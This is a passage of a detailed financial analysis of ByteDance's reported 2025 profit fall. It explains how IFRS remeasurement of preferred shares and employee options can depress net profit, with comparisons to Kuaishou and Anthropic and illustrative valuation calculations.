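Li's word "fluctuations" is also weak evidence that ByteDance remeasures its options as a liability rather than fixing the charge at the start. But he used the word for options and preferred shares together, and the cost of equity-settled awards also varies with how many a company grants.

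### Doubao shares

In October 2025 ByteDance's Seed research team introduced a second kind of award, tied to the value of the Doubao AI business instead of the whole group. 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed豆包股价格升至14.85美元* (2026) describes a pilot of "virtual shares" with a repurchase mechanism similar to that of ByteDance options. The grant price was $10, according to 凤凰网's *豆包的下一步是拆分吗？* (2026). ByteDance launched the first repurchase on 15 April 2026, at $13.08, and raised the price to $14.85 in June.

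By August the price was $17.02. 凤凰网's *字节调整豆包股价格至17.02美元，并开启现金兑换豆包股窗口* (2026) reports that the awards go mainly to Seed's model developers and staff on the main Doubao app, along with some people in closely connected teams. ByteDance was also granting more of them, worth up to about 5% of total pay for some employees. Eligible staff could swap part of their cash pay for Doubao shares, with limits such as 20% or 30%. They could already take their year-end bonuses in this form, as Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"* reported in May.

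These awards are probably cash-settled. Grant Thornton's *Insights into IFRS 2* (2026) lists phantom shares, which pay employees the cash value of a given number of shares, as a common cash-settled award. The Doubao plan's virtual shares, which the company repurchases, look similar, although the plan's full terms are not public and might include a right to real shares. If the awards are cash-settled, the 70% rise in the share price from $10 to $17.02 increases ByteDance's costs.

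However, most of that increase falls in 2026. The pilot covered one division and ran for at most three months of 2025, so it can't have added much to that year's costs.

### What could have raised option costs in 2025?

There is good evidence that ByteDance granted more awards. *ByteDance accelerates vesting schedule to quarterly for staff* (TechNode, 2024) reports that ByteDance announced in January 2024 that annual incentives from 2025 would combine a cash bonus, capped at three months' salary, with performance options. *ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%* (Lv, 2025) reports that ByteDance told staff in December 2025 that its total bonus spending for the year, including performance options, would rise by 35%. Neither source separates options from cash. Some of the cost of the larger pool may fall in 2026 or later, because ByteDance spreads the cost of options over their vesting period.

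Deep News' *ByteDance's Seed Division Issues Million-Level Stock Options* (2025) reports that Seed staff could also get extra grants of 90,000, 110,000 or 130,000 options a month for about 18 months. These figures are probably values in yuan, since 90,000 shares at ByteDance's buyback price of $200.41 would be worth $18 million a month for one employee. In yuan, each person would get between 1.6 million and 2.3 million over the 18 months. The awards vest as employees receive them, so much of the cost of the early ones would fall in 2025.

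Li counted cash bonuses as a cost but left out the cost of options. If the move towards options replaced part of ByteDance's cash bonuses, profit on his measure would improve even with total pay unchanged.

The higher value of each award probably mattered less. The buyback price for current employees was about 11% higher in autumn 2025 than a year earlier, so the same number of new awards would have cost about 11% more. But ByteDance seems to set at least some awards in money terms, since the Seed grants look like yuan amounts and the Doubao swaps are percentages of total pay. It would grant fewer of those awards when the price rises.

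Changes to the terms of existing awards may also have raised costs. If a company changes an equity-settled award in the employee's favour, IFRS 2 requires it to record any added value as an extra cost, and faster vesting means charges are recorded sooner. In January 2024 ByteDance moved from yearly to quarterly vesting. Feng reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance allows employees to cash in stock options earlier* that staff would also receive 20% of their awards after the first year, up from 15%. Those changes would have started to affect costs in 2024, so they don't readily explain a jump in 2025. The smaller discount for former employees did begin in 2025, and it would increase the cost of their awards if ByteDance treats them as cash-settled.

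The effect of remeasurement is harder to judge because it depends on which price is closest to ByteDance's year-end valuation. The autumn prices for current staff suggest no acceleration, since they rose by $21 between 2023 and 2024 and by $19 between 2024 and 2025. The following spring's prices do suggest acceleration. They rose by about $19 between March 2024 and March 2025, and then by about $40 to reach $229.50 in April 2026, a price that 华尔街见闻's *字节上调期权价格 涨幅约5%* (2026) confirms. If the April price reflects ByteDance's value in December, the charge per award could have roughly doubled in 2025.

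Even then, remeasuring employee awards could explain only a small part of the fall in profit. A price of $200.41 and a valuation of about $330 billion imply roughly 1.65 billion shares. A $40 rise in the share price would add about $0.7 billion to the cost of awards covering 1% of the company. If ByteDance's IFRS profit for 2024 was near the reported $33 billion, a 70% fall would be about $23 billion. A charge that large would require employees to hold fully vested, cash-settled awards over about a third of the company. Li's explanation therefore depends mainly on the preferred shares, unless ByteDance also granted far more awards than these reports suggest.

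## Where has the same accounting produced large paper losses before?

Changes in the value of ByteDance's convertible securities have already moved its net profit by far more than the roughly $23 billion at issue for 2025. They accounted for $75.6 billion of the $84.9 billion net loss the company reported in 2021. Kuaishou reported losses with the same cause before it listed in Hong Kong in February 2021, as did Anthropic, the American company behind the AI chatbot Claude, before it listed in New York in November 2026. Both had to publish accounts to list, so outsiders can see how their underlying businesses were doing.

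### ByteDance's loss in 2021

In August 2022 ByteDance sent its employees a report on its finances. The company was issuing restricted stock to more than 30,000 of them, and the disclosures ran to over 100 pages, according to ETCentric's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Sees Losses Rise but Shows Profit* (2022). The *Wall Street Journal* saw the report that autumn, and Fox Business' *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth* carries its account. Pandaily reports that people close to ByteDance confirmed the figures to the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily.

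| ByteDance in 2021 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 61.7 |
| Cost of sales | −27.4 |
| Research and development | −14.6 |
| Selling and marketing | −19.2 |
| Other operating costs (by subtraction) | −7.7 |
| **Operating loss** | **−7.15** |
| Market-value changes on convertible securities | −75.6 |
| Other items and tax (by subtraction) | −2.2 |
| **Net loss** | **−84.9** |

ByteDance's operating costs exceeded its revenue by $7.15 billion, or about 12 cents per dollar of sales. This operating loss was more than three times the $2.14 billion loss of 2020, but it made up only 8% of the net loss, while the convertible securities made up 89%. Some of the operating loss may also have been non-cash, because operating costs normally include share-based pay, which the press accounts don't list separately.

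LatePost argued at the time that the $75.6 billion reflected ByteDance's valuation, not its profitability. ByteDance's cash holdings support this. The company reported net losses of about $130 billion over 2020 and 2021 but still had about $34.1 billion in cash at the end of 2021.

The effect then shrank quickly. ByteDance's net loss fell to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2022, from $29.1 billion a year earlier, while revenue grew by almost 54% and the company made an operating profit. The operating loss for all of 2021 was only $7.15 billion, so most of the $24.4 billion improvement almost certainly came from a smaller charge on the convertible securities. The *Journal* suggested that ByteDance might have readjusted its valuation after the Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies. But a cut in the valuation would have produced a gain, and ByteDance still made a net loss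 despite its operating profit. Its estimated value therefore probably kept rising, but more slowly, unless tax or losses on other investments outweighed a gain.

### Two errors in the coverage

ByteDance had issued these securities, so its loss came from a rise in their value. The Fox Business article's explanation, that an unrealised loss occurs when a security's market value drops before anyone has sold it, applies to an investor who owns the security. The article's remark about 2022 only makes sense if rising values caused ByteDance's losses. If falling values had caused them, a lower valuation would have made the net loss bigger.

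Pandaily made a different mistake, describing the $75.6 billion charge as a decrease of more than 76% from 2020. Fox Business reported an increase of more than 76%, which matches the 2020 results. A 76% increase implies a 2020 charge of about $43 billion, and adding that year's operating loss gives about $45 billion, the net loss Reuters reported. A 76% decrease would imply a 2020 charge of about $315 billion, seven times the entire net loss.

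### A minimum for the investors' stake

The charges give a rough minimum for the share of ByteDance that holders of these securities own. They total about $119 billion for 2020 and 2021. Each charge increases the liability by the amount charged, so ByteDance must have owed at least $119 billion by the end of 2021, unless it had bought back or converted some of the securities by then.

ETCentric reports that a buyback plan valued ByteDance at $300 billion in 2022. At that valuation, the holders' claim was at least 40% of the company. If ByteDance used a $400 billion valuation at the end of 2021, the claim was at least about 30%. The true share was probably higher, because the $119 billion excludes the money the investors originally paid and any charges from before 2020.

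At a stake of 30% to 40%, every $100 billion rise in ByteDance's value would reduce its net profit by $30 billion to $40 billion. Buybacks and new share issues may have changed the stake since 2021, so this is only a starting point for estimating later years.

### Kuaishou before and after its listing

LatePost gave Kuaishou and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, as earlier examples of the effect. Both published prospectuses with net losses of tens of billions of yuan for similar reasons. Kuaishou is an especially good comparison for ByteDance because it competes with Douyin, reports under IFRS and publishes an adjusted result that leaves out almost the same items as Li did. Kuaishou's *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2021* gives the full calculation:

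| RMB billion | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 58.8 | 81.1 |
| **Operating loss** | **−10.3** | **−27.7** |
| Loss on preferred shares | −106.8 | −51.3 |
| Other items and tax | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| **Reported net loss** | **−116.6** | **−78.1** |
| Add back loss on preferred shares | +106.8 | +51.3 |
| Add back share-based pay | +1.8 | +7.8 |
| Add back value changes on investments | +0.1 | +0.1 |
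| **Adjusted net loss** | **−7.9** | **−18.9** |

Kuaishou's business did much worse in 2021, even though its reported loss fell by a third. Its operating loss rose by 168% and its adjusted loss by 140%. Kuaishou increased its selling and marketing costs by RMB17.6 billion, to more than half of revenue, in what it called intense competition for users. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of its services) rose by only RMB10.2 billion. Share-based pay more than quadrupled, but that explains only about a third of the increase in the operating loss.

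Kuaishou's RMB51.3 billion charge for 2021 arose in the few weeks between the start of the year and its February listing. The company had previously relied on estimates of its own value, but it used the offering price to remeasure the preferred shares one last time. Kuaishou had no such charge after the listing, and in the second half of 2021 its net loss of RMB13.3 billion was almost the same as its operating loss of RMB13.2 billion.

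Comparing fourth quarters is even more misleading than comparing full years. Kuaishou lost RMB19.3 billion in the last quarter of 2020, of which RMB17.7 billion was on preferred shares. A year later, with no preferred shares left, it lost RMB6.2 billion. Its net loss fell by 68%, although its operating loss more than quadrupled from RMB1.4 billion to RMB5.8 billion.

Kuaishou's listing ended only one of the two main adjustments. Its adjusted loss for the second half of 2021 was RMB8.2 billion, still RMB5.1 billion smaller than its reported loss. Most of that gap was presumably share-based pay, which listed companies continue to grant.

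The paper losses also built up over several years. Kuaishou reported a net loss every year from 2017 to 2021. These losses totaled about RMB247 billion, more than its revenue of about RMB208 billion over the same period. It still finished 2021 with RMB92.5 billion of assets.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic reports under US GAAP and had raised part of its money through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can swap for shares. The notes became far more valuable in 2026 because the company's value rose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the three months to September, mostly because these notes rose in value, and an operating loss of only $567 million.

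Sacra's *Anthropic* gives more exact figures from the company's filing, and EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) covers the first half of the year:

| $ billion, 2026 | January–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** | **−0.6** | **−1.3** |
| Change in value of notes and similar items | −72.4 | −21.9 | −94.3 |
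| Other items (by subtraction) | −7.6 | −0.8 | −8.5 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** | **−23.3** | **−104.0** |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

*Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the third-quarter operating loss as $536 million. The correct figure is almost certainly $567 million, because that is the difference between the operating losses for the first nine months ($1,260 million) and the first six ($693 million).

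Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and concluded that it was profitable. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, looked at much the same accounts and described profit as "still elusive".

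Anthropic made a small operating loss over the nine months, as losses in the first and third quarters outweighed a $974 million operating profit in the second. It blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It also booked about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges and stock-based pay, it made an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, about $300 million more than in the previous quarter, but its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Li said ByteDance's profit also grew on his measure while its operating margin shrank.

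The adjustments that turned an operating loss of $0.57 billion into an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion total about $3.1 billion. If $2 billion of that was donation matching, stock-based pay was about $1.1 billion, a twentieth of the charge on the notes and similar items. At Anthropic, as at Kuaishou, the investors' securities had a much larger effect than employees' stock-based pay.

### How a rising share price became a $22 billion charge

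*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon held all of Anthropic's convertible notes still outstanding in September 2026, and that it had originally invested $8.0 billion in them between 2023 and 2025. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic was carrying the notes as a liability of $130.5 billion, or $70.91 for each share Amazon would receive on converting them.

Those two figures imply that the notes would convert into about 1.84 billion shares. The third-quarter charge of $21.9 billion is about $11.90 per share. Subtracting that from $70.91 gives a value of about $59 at the end of June, close to the $58.90 (adjusted for a later share split) that investors paid in Anthropic's funding round of May and June. The charge therefore closely matches what the rise in Anthropic's estimated share price would produce, though not exactly, because the $21.9 billion also includes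 some other financing instruments.

Amazon and Anthropic valued the same notes differently on the same date. Amazon recorded them at $146.2 billion, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did. Cape Fear Advisors notes that some gap is normal, since a liability's fair value reflects the issuer's own credit, but finds no explanation for one this large. The gap is more than ten times Anthropic's operating loss for the nine months. ByteDance has to make the same kind of estimate each year, and outsiders can't compare its estimate with anyone else's.

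Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November 2026 listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By then, Amazon's notes were converting into nonvoting preferred stock. If Anthropic values them above $70.91 a share when they convert, it will book one last charge.

### Why convertible notes have this effect under US GAAP

A convertible note is a liability under both US GAAP and IFRS, unlike most redeemable preferred stock. The note is a loan that the company has to repay when it falls due, unless the lender converts it first.

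US GAAP lets a company measure such a note at fair value instead of amortised cost and record changes in that value in net income, except those caused by the company's own credit risk. A company that doesn't choose this option may still have to remeasure the conversion right separately. Anthropic carries the whole note at fair value, which suggests that it chose the option. It attributed the nine-month charge to increases in its "enterprise valuation".

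Whether an investor's gain produces a paper loss for the company depends partly on the type of security. Besides the notes, Amazon holds nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic that it valued at $92.5 billion in September. That stock also gained value as Anthropic grew, but under US GAAP a rise in the value of ordinary preferred stock normally causes no loss for the company that issued it.

ByteDance's paper losses were so large for its size partly because a larger share of the company counted toward them. Anthropic's last funding round, at $965 billion, implies about 16.4 billion shares, so Amazon's notes represented about 11% of the company. Only growth in the value of that 11% reduced Anthropic's profit. At ByteDance the equivalent share was probably at least 30%, because IFRS can bring preferred shares into the calculation too. ByteDance therefore recorded about $119 billion of charges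 in two years while it was worth perhaps $300 billion to $400 billion, whereas Anthropic recorded $94 billion in nine months and was worth more than $1 trillion by the end of that period.

### The operating losses underneath

In all three companies, investors held securities that counted as debt, the company restated that debt at its current value, and the value was rising fast. The share of the net loss that came from these restatements is a poor guide to how the business was doing, however:

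| | Share of net loss from remeasurement | Operating loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2021 | 89% | 12% |
| Kuaishou, 2020 | 92% | 18% |
| Kuaishou, 2021 | 66% | 34% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | 91% | 4% |

Remeasurement accounted for about nine-tenths of the net loss in three of these cases, but operating losses ranged from 4% of revenue at Anthropic to 18% at Kuaishou. Anthropic was close to breaking even. Kuaishou was spending heavily to win users and would have made a large loss under any accounting rules. ByteDance was in between, and its operating loss was growing quickly.

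These cases make Li's explanation for 2025 plausible because remeasurement can easily outweigh a company's operating result. But they don't show that ByteDance's 2025 profit grew excluding remeasurement. Operating losses widened at both ByteDance and Kuaishou in 2021, so it would have been a bad year for both even without the loss on investors' securities.

Kuaishou's net result improved in 2021 despite a RMB51.3 billion loss on its preferred shares, because it had lost RMB106.8 billion on them in 2020. The charge's effect on ByteDance's 2025 profit drop likewise depends on how much the charge changed from 2024, not on its size alone.

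## What does the 2025 profit look like without the excluded items?

Without the preferred-share and option costs, ByteDance's profit probably grew by 27% in 2025, from about $33 billion to $42 billion. Both figures come from press reports that don't state their accounting basis, so matching them to Li Liang's description is an inference. If the match is right, the excluded items reduced ByteDance's 2025 profit by $32 billion to $42 billion, leaving a net profit under IFRS of less than $10 billion.

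### The reported figures

Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Drives ByteDance’s 29% Growth While China Business Slows* (2025) put 2024 net profit at around $33 billion on revenue of $155 billion, citing people briefed on the numbers. The Information reported the same profit, citing one unnamed person, and eNCA's *TikTok fuels ByteDance revenue as US ban looms* repeats The Information's figure of 6% for profit growth.

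There are three competing accounts of 2025. *TikTok owner ByteDance on track for US$50b profit in 2025* (Wong and Lee, 2025) reported in December that the company had made about $40 billion in nine months, had already beaten its internal target and was heading for roughly $50 billion. The 70% figure followed in April. In September 2026, The Information published *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, based on three people with knowledge of the results. Two Chinese-language summaries of that article, by 董 and in 信報's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%*, also say that net profit for the whole of 2025 rose 27% to $42 billion and revenue rose 29% to about $200 billion. ByteDance did not comment on The Information's figures, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：字节跳动上半年营收同比增长30%，因加大AI投入上半年净利润下降* (2026).

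| Published | Period | Net profit | Change on the year | Stated basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2024 | About $33 billion | Up 6% | None | Bloomberg Law, eNCA |
| December 2025 | January–September 2025 | About $40 billion | Not given | None | Wong and Lee |
| December 2025 | 2025 (forecast) | Roughly $50 billion | Not given | None | Wong and Lee |
| 20 April 2026 | 2025 | Not given | Down more than 70% | IFRS, according to Li | Yang, Lv |
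| September 2026 | 2025 | $42 billion | Up 27% | None | 董, 信報 |

The April and September reports give very different profit figures but nearly the same revenue. Yang and Liu reported in *ByteDance's 2024 Revenue Shows Importance of TikTok* that international revenue was $39 billion in 2024, which leaves $116 billion for China. If international revenue grew by 50% and Chinese revenue by 20%, as the April sources said, total revenue in 2025 was about $198 billion, close to the September figure of about $200 billion. Both groups of sources therefore seem to have seen real results for the same year, so bad information is unlikely to explain the difference in profit.

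Sacra, which sells data on private businesses, gives a lower estimate of $186 billion for 2025 revenue in its profile *ByteDance*. That equals the sales target Wong and Lee mentioned in December, so the figure is probably that target rather than actual revenue.

### Two measures of profit

The September report puts ByteDance's 2025 profit up 27%, while the April reports put it down more than 70%. Unless one of them is wrong, the reports use different measures of profit. Li's reply supports that reading, because he accepted the 70% figure as an IFRS number and said that profit had grown on another basis.

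The $33 billion for 2024 goes with the measure that rose, because The Information's 27% growth rate starts from it.

This makes the press estimates of $9 billion to $10 billion in profit for 2025 unreliable. Both Lv and the South China Morning Post, as reported by Index.vn, applied the fall in IFRS profit to a starting figure that appears to come from the other profit measure.

The newspapers' estimates would be right only if the two measures of profit were equal in 2024, meaning that the excluded items added up to about zero. ByteDance granted options throughout 2024, which is an expense. A gain on the preferred shares would have had to cancel that expense, but the company's buyback price was rising, which suggests a loss. The IFRS profit was therefore probably below $33 billion in 2024 and below the newspapers' figure of $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025.

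Another version of Sacra's profile makes a related mistake by describing the 70% fall as "reversing" the forecast of about $50 billion. The two figures use different measures of profit, so the fall doesn't show that ByteDance was on course for a record year and then lost most of that profit in a few months.

The items left out of the $42 billion are harder to establish. Li's description is the best guide, since it is the only public statement from inside ByteDance that profit grew on some measure in 2025. But the $42 billion might leave out only the losses on preferred shares and still count options as a cost. It might also leave out changes in the value of ByteDance's own investments, as Kuaishou's adjusted result does. Accounts prepared under US GAAP would also keep most preferred-share losses out of net profit, though no source mentions that ByteDance has such accounts. The estimate below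 treats the $42 billion as profit before either of Li's items is deducted. If that is wrong, the estimate measures the cost of whatever else separates the two figures.

### Estimating the excluded items

Let E be the net cost of the excluded items in a given year, in billions of dollars and after any effect on tax. Then:

IFRS net profit = profit before the excluded items − E

That gives an IFRS profit of 33 − E(2024) in 2024 and 42 − E(2025) in 2025. Since IFRS profit fell by more than 70%, the 2025 figure must be less than 30% of the 2024 one:

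42 − E(2025) < 0.3 × (33 − E(2024))

Rearranging this gives a minimum for the excluded items in 2025:

E(2025) > 32.1 + 0.3 × E(2024)

The formula works only if ByteDance made an IFRS profit in 2024, because a percentage fall from a loss would be meaningless. It gives these results for three possible values of E(2024), all in billions of dollars:

| E(2024) | IFRS profit, 2024 | IFRS profit, 2025 (less than) | E(2025) (more than) | Increase in E (more than) |
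|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 9.9 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| 10 | 23 | 6.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| 20 | 13 | 3.9 | 38.1 | 18.1 |

The more the excluded items cost in 2024, the less that cost had to rise in 2025 to produce the 70% fall. If the items had already reduced IFRS profit to $13 billion in 2024, their cost had to rise by about $18 billion. If they cost nothing in 2024, it had to rise by $32 billion.

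E(2025) must also be less than $42 billion, because the April sources described a smaller profit, not a loss. Together with the minimum, this puts the cost between $32 billion and $42 billion, or 16% to 21% of ByteDance's revenue, as long as E(2024) was zero or more and still left a profit in 2024. The cost could be lower only if the excluded items produced a net gain in 2024. A gain of $10 billion would reduce the minimum to $29.1 billion.

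The range narrows further if "more than 70%" implies less than 80%, as it normally would. E(2025) would then be between $32.1 billion and $35.4 billion in the first row of the table, and between $38.1 billion and $39.4 billion in the last. Rounding in the $33 billion and $42 billion figures changes these limits by less than $1 billion.

The calculation can't test Li's explanation, because it takes the reported profits as given and would produce a value for E even if the explanation were false. ByteDance's valuation provides separate evidence, since a large loss on preferred shares requires a large rise in the company's value.

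### ByteDance's valuation from 2024 to 2026

ByteDance has no market price, but it sets a price each time it buys back shares. Outside investors also trade the shares among themselves and estimate the shares' value in their own accounts. Sacra lists many of these prices up to November 2025. The later ones come from 钛媒体, 董 and The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026).

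| Date | ByteDance's buyback price | Company value at that price | Company value in outside deals and estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | | Over $400 billion (SoftBank's Vision Fund) |
| September 2024 | | | $230 billion (private share trading) |
| Autumn 2024 | About $181 | About $300 billion* | |
| January 2025 | | | $215 billion (private share trading) |
| March 2025 | $189.90 | $312–315 billion | |
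| August 2025 | $200.41 | Over $330 billion | |
| November 2025 | | | $480 billion (Capital Today buys a block of shares) |
| February 2026 | | | $550 billion (General Atlantic sells shares) |
| April 2026 | $229.50 | About $380 billion* | |
| June 2026 | | | Over $600 billion (private share trading) |
| September 2026 | | | $630 billion (estimate by CapLight, which tracks private trades) |
| November 2026 | $241.35 | About $400 billion | |

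(Values marked with an asterisk assume 1.65 billion shares, the number that the other buybacks imply.)

ByteDance's buyback price rose steadily, while prices in outside deals varied widely. Around the end of 2024, private trades valued the company at little more than half of SoftBank's estimate. ByteDance faced a deadline to sell TikTok or see the United States ban it, which may explain why some buyers wanted a large discount. A year later the discount had gone, and prices in outside deals were far above the buyback price.

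钛媒体 argues that ByteDance deliberately keeps its share price low to avoid promising investors a valuation that its results can't support. It attributes the higher outside prices to scarcity and buyers' fear of missing out. The gap has lasted. A shareholder letter seen by The Information set the November 2026 price 20% above that of a year earlier, but this still valued the company below the Capital Today deal of November 2025.

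Neither series is enough to determine the value ByteDance used in its accounts. The accounts need a fair value on 31 December, and a buyback price is weak evidence of that because the company sets it. The Capital Today deal is better evidence in some ways, because the buyer won the shares in an auction a few weeks before the year-end. But it was a single block that may have gone to an unusually keen bidder, so ByteDance's valuer could reasonably have given the price only partial weight.

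The Business Times also provides the clearest evidence so far that investors have a redemption right. If ByteDance does not go public by a set deadline, outside shareholders gain the right to sell their entire stakes back to the company. In November 2026 it proposed extending that deadline by four years, to 11 December 2030, so the existing one falls in December 2026. Such a right is enough to make shares a liability under IFRS. The article does not give the price ByteDance would have to pay or the classes of shares covered.

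### Is the rise in value large enough?

The loss on preferred shares is roughly the preferred investors' stake multiplied by the rise in the company's value. Neither number is public, so the example below only illustrates the calculation and does not estimate ByteDance's actual charge.

This estimate assumes that preferred shareholders own half of ByteDance. The company's losses in 2020 and 2021 implied a minimum of 30% to 40%. Sacra reports that international investors own 60% of the company, founders and Chinese investors 20%, and employees 20%. The 60% is only a loose guide to the preferred stake, because some international investors may hold ordinary shares and some Chinese investors may hold preferred shares.

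The rise in ByteDance's value during 2025 can reasonably be estimated from the first buyback price after each year-end, which was $189.90 in March 2025 and $229.50 in April 2026. That is a 21% increase over thirteen months, or about 19% over twelve. For a company worth about $315 billion, a 19% rise is about $60 billion, and half of that is $30 billion.

A $30 billion loss is just below the $32.1 billion minimum, and option costs would come on top. So the explanation looks about the right size. The same method has to work for 2024 too, however, because the fall in profit depends on both years. The buyback price rose by $18.90 between March 2024 and March 2025, which adds $31 billion to the company's value and gives a preferred-share loss of about $16 billion. Suppose also that options cost $10 billion in each year. The accounts would then look like this:

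| $ billion (illustrative) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the excluded items | 33 | 42 |
| Loss on preferred shares | −16 | −30 |
| Option costs | −10 | −10 |
| **IFRS net profit** | **7** | **2** |

IFRS profit falls by 71%, even though profit before the excluded items rises by 27% and option costs are the same in both years. Option costs of $10 billion would be 5% of ByteDance's 2025 revenue, which is not outlandish, since Kuaishou's share-based pay was almost 10% of its revenue in 2021.

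The result depends heavily on the stake. The next table keeps the same rises in value and shows what yearly option costs, assumed equal in 2024 and 2025, would make profit fall by more than 70% but still leave a profit in 2025.

| Assumed stake | Preferred-share loss, 2024 | Preferred-share loss, 2025 | Yearly option costs that fit | Highest possible IFRS profit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 18 | None | – |
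| 40% | 12 | 24 | 17–18 | 1 |
| 50% | 16 | 30 | 10–12 | 2 |
| 60% | 19 | 36 | 2–6 | 4 |

(All amounts are in billions of dollars and illustrative.)

Li's explanation easily fits the figures if the preferred shares represent a stake of 50% to 60%. At 40%, it requires very large option costs, and at 30%, it works only if option costs rose between the two years. In every scenario that fits, ByteDance's IFRS profit for 2025 was $4 billion or less, well below the press estimates. If the $42 billion already counts options as a cost, the preferred shares must account for the whole gap, which would require a stake of about 63% to 70%.

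The result depends just as much on the choice of dates. Buyback prices from the autumn before each year-end rose by about $21 a share between 2023 and 2024 and by about $19 between 2024 and 2025. Using those prices and a stake of one half, the preferred-share loss would have been about $17 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025. Because that loss shrinks slightly, it can't have caused the 70% fall in profit. If options cost $10 billion in 2024, they would have had to cost more than $24 billion in 2025 to explain the fall, and nothing in the reporting suggests a jump of that size.

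So the buyback record supports Li only if ByteDance's value in December 2025 was closer to its April buyback price than to its August one. It probably was, because the Capital Today deal came between the two buybacks at a valuation almost 50% above August's, and anyone valuing the company at the end of December would have had to take that deal into account.

Taking the outside prices at face value creates the opposite problem, a loss that is too large:

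| Value at end of 2024 | Value at end of 2025 | Rise | Loss with a 30% stake | Loss with a 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $315 billion (buyback) | $480 billion | $165 billion | $50 billion | $83 billion |
| $315 billion (buyback) | $550 billion | $235 billion | $71 billion | $118 billion |
| $400 billion (SoftBank) | $480 billion | $80 billion | $24 billion | $40 billion |
| $400 billion (SoftBank) | $550 billion | $150 billion | $45 billion | $75 billion |

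Any loss above $42 billion would have wiped out ByteDance's profit, so with a stake of one half, the value in its accounts can't have risen by more than $84 billion during the year. If the company had switched from a value based on its buybacks to one based on the outside deals, it would have reported a net loss for 2025, even with a stake of only 30%.

This limits how much the valuation could have risen, but not how high it was. If ByteDance valued itself at $400 billion at the end of 2024, as SoftBank did, it could have used $480 billion a year later and still reported a small profit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ByteDance's accounts follow its own buyback price or its investors' higher estimates, because either can produce a charge of the right size if the company used the same kind of price in both years.

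### Did margins fall in the second half?

Li's claim about operating margin can also be checked against the later figures. According to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*, he conceded that the margin fell in the second half of 2025, but less steeply than the media had reported. In Caixin's version of his statement, it "dipped slightly".

ByteDance's half-year results for 2025 can be worked out backwards from those for 2026. The company made about $20 billion on revenue of about $120 billion in the first half of 2026, with revenue up around 30% and net profit down by a single-digit percentage. Revenue a year earlier was therefore about $92 billion. This agrees well with quarterly figures from Sacra, which add up to roughly $91 billion. Profit a year earlier was between $20.2 billion, if the fall was 1%, and $22.0 billion, if it was 9%. Subtracting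 those amounts from the totals for 2025 gives the second half:

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $92 billion | $108 billion |
| Net profit, if it later fell by 1% | $20.2 billion | $21.8 billion |
| Net margin | 22% | 20% |
| Net profit, if it later fell by 9% | $22.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Net margin | 24% | 19% |

Net margin fell from 22–24% in the first half to 19–20% in the second, a drop of two to five percentage points. Because the profit figures are rounded, the actual drop could be almost zero or nearly seven points. Revenue grew by about $15 billion between the two halves, while profit barely changed.

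These are net margins, but Li spoke of operating margin. Tax, interest and investment gains can change net margin without changing operating margin. Operating profit is also normally calculated after deducting option costs, so a rise in those costs during the second half would have reduced operating margin but not a profit figure that excludes them. Li may also have been comparing the second half of 2025 with the second half of 2024, for which no figures are available. Compared with ByteDance's net margin of 21% for the whole of 2024, the fall would be one to three points.

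Even so, the figures fit Li's account far better than the claim he was answering. If profit had dropped from $33 billion to less than $10 billion because of spending in the second half, ByteDance would have lost more than $10 billion in those six months, after making over $20 billion in the previous six. Its second-half margin would have been about minus 10%. A fall to 19% or 20% is much milder, though "slightly" would understate it at the upper end of the range.

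The nine-month profit in Bloomberg's December report doesn't fit either story well. If ByteDance made $40 billion by the end of September and $42 billion in the full year, it made only $2 billion in the last quarter. Since it made $20 billion to $22 billion in the first half, it would have made $18 billion to $20 billion in the third quarter. Its profit margin would then have been at least a third in the third quarter and about 4% in the fourth. Heavy spending late in the year could have reduced fourth-quarter profit, but it wouldn't explain why the third quarter was so profitable.

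The $40 billion profit after nine months is even harder to reconcile with the 70% figure, because ending the year below $10 billion would require a loss of more than $30 billion in one quarter. Ordinary costs could hardly cause such a loss at a company with quarterly revenue of more than $50 billion. A single year-end revaluation of the preferred shares could cause it, if the $40 billion was an IFRS figure and ByteDance had not yet booked that year's charge. This would explain the gap between $40 billion and the final IFRS profit, but not a forecast of $50 billion when profit before the excluded items came to $42 billion.

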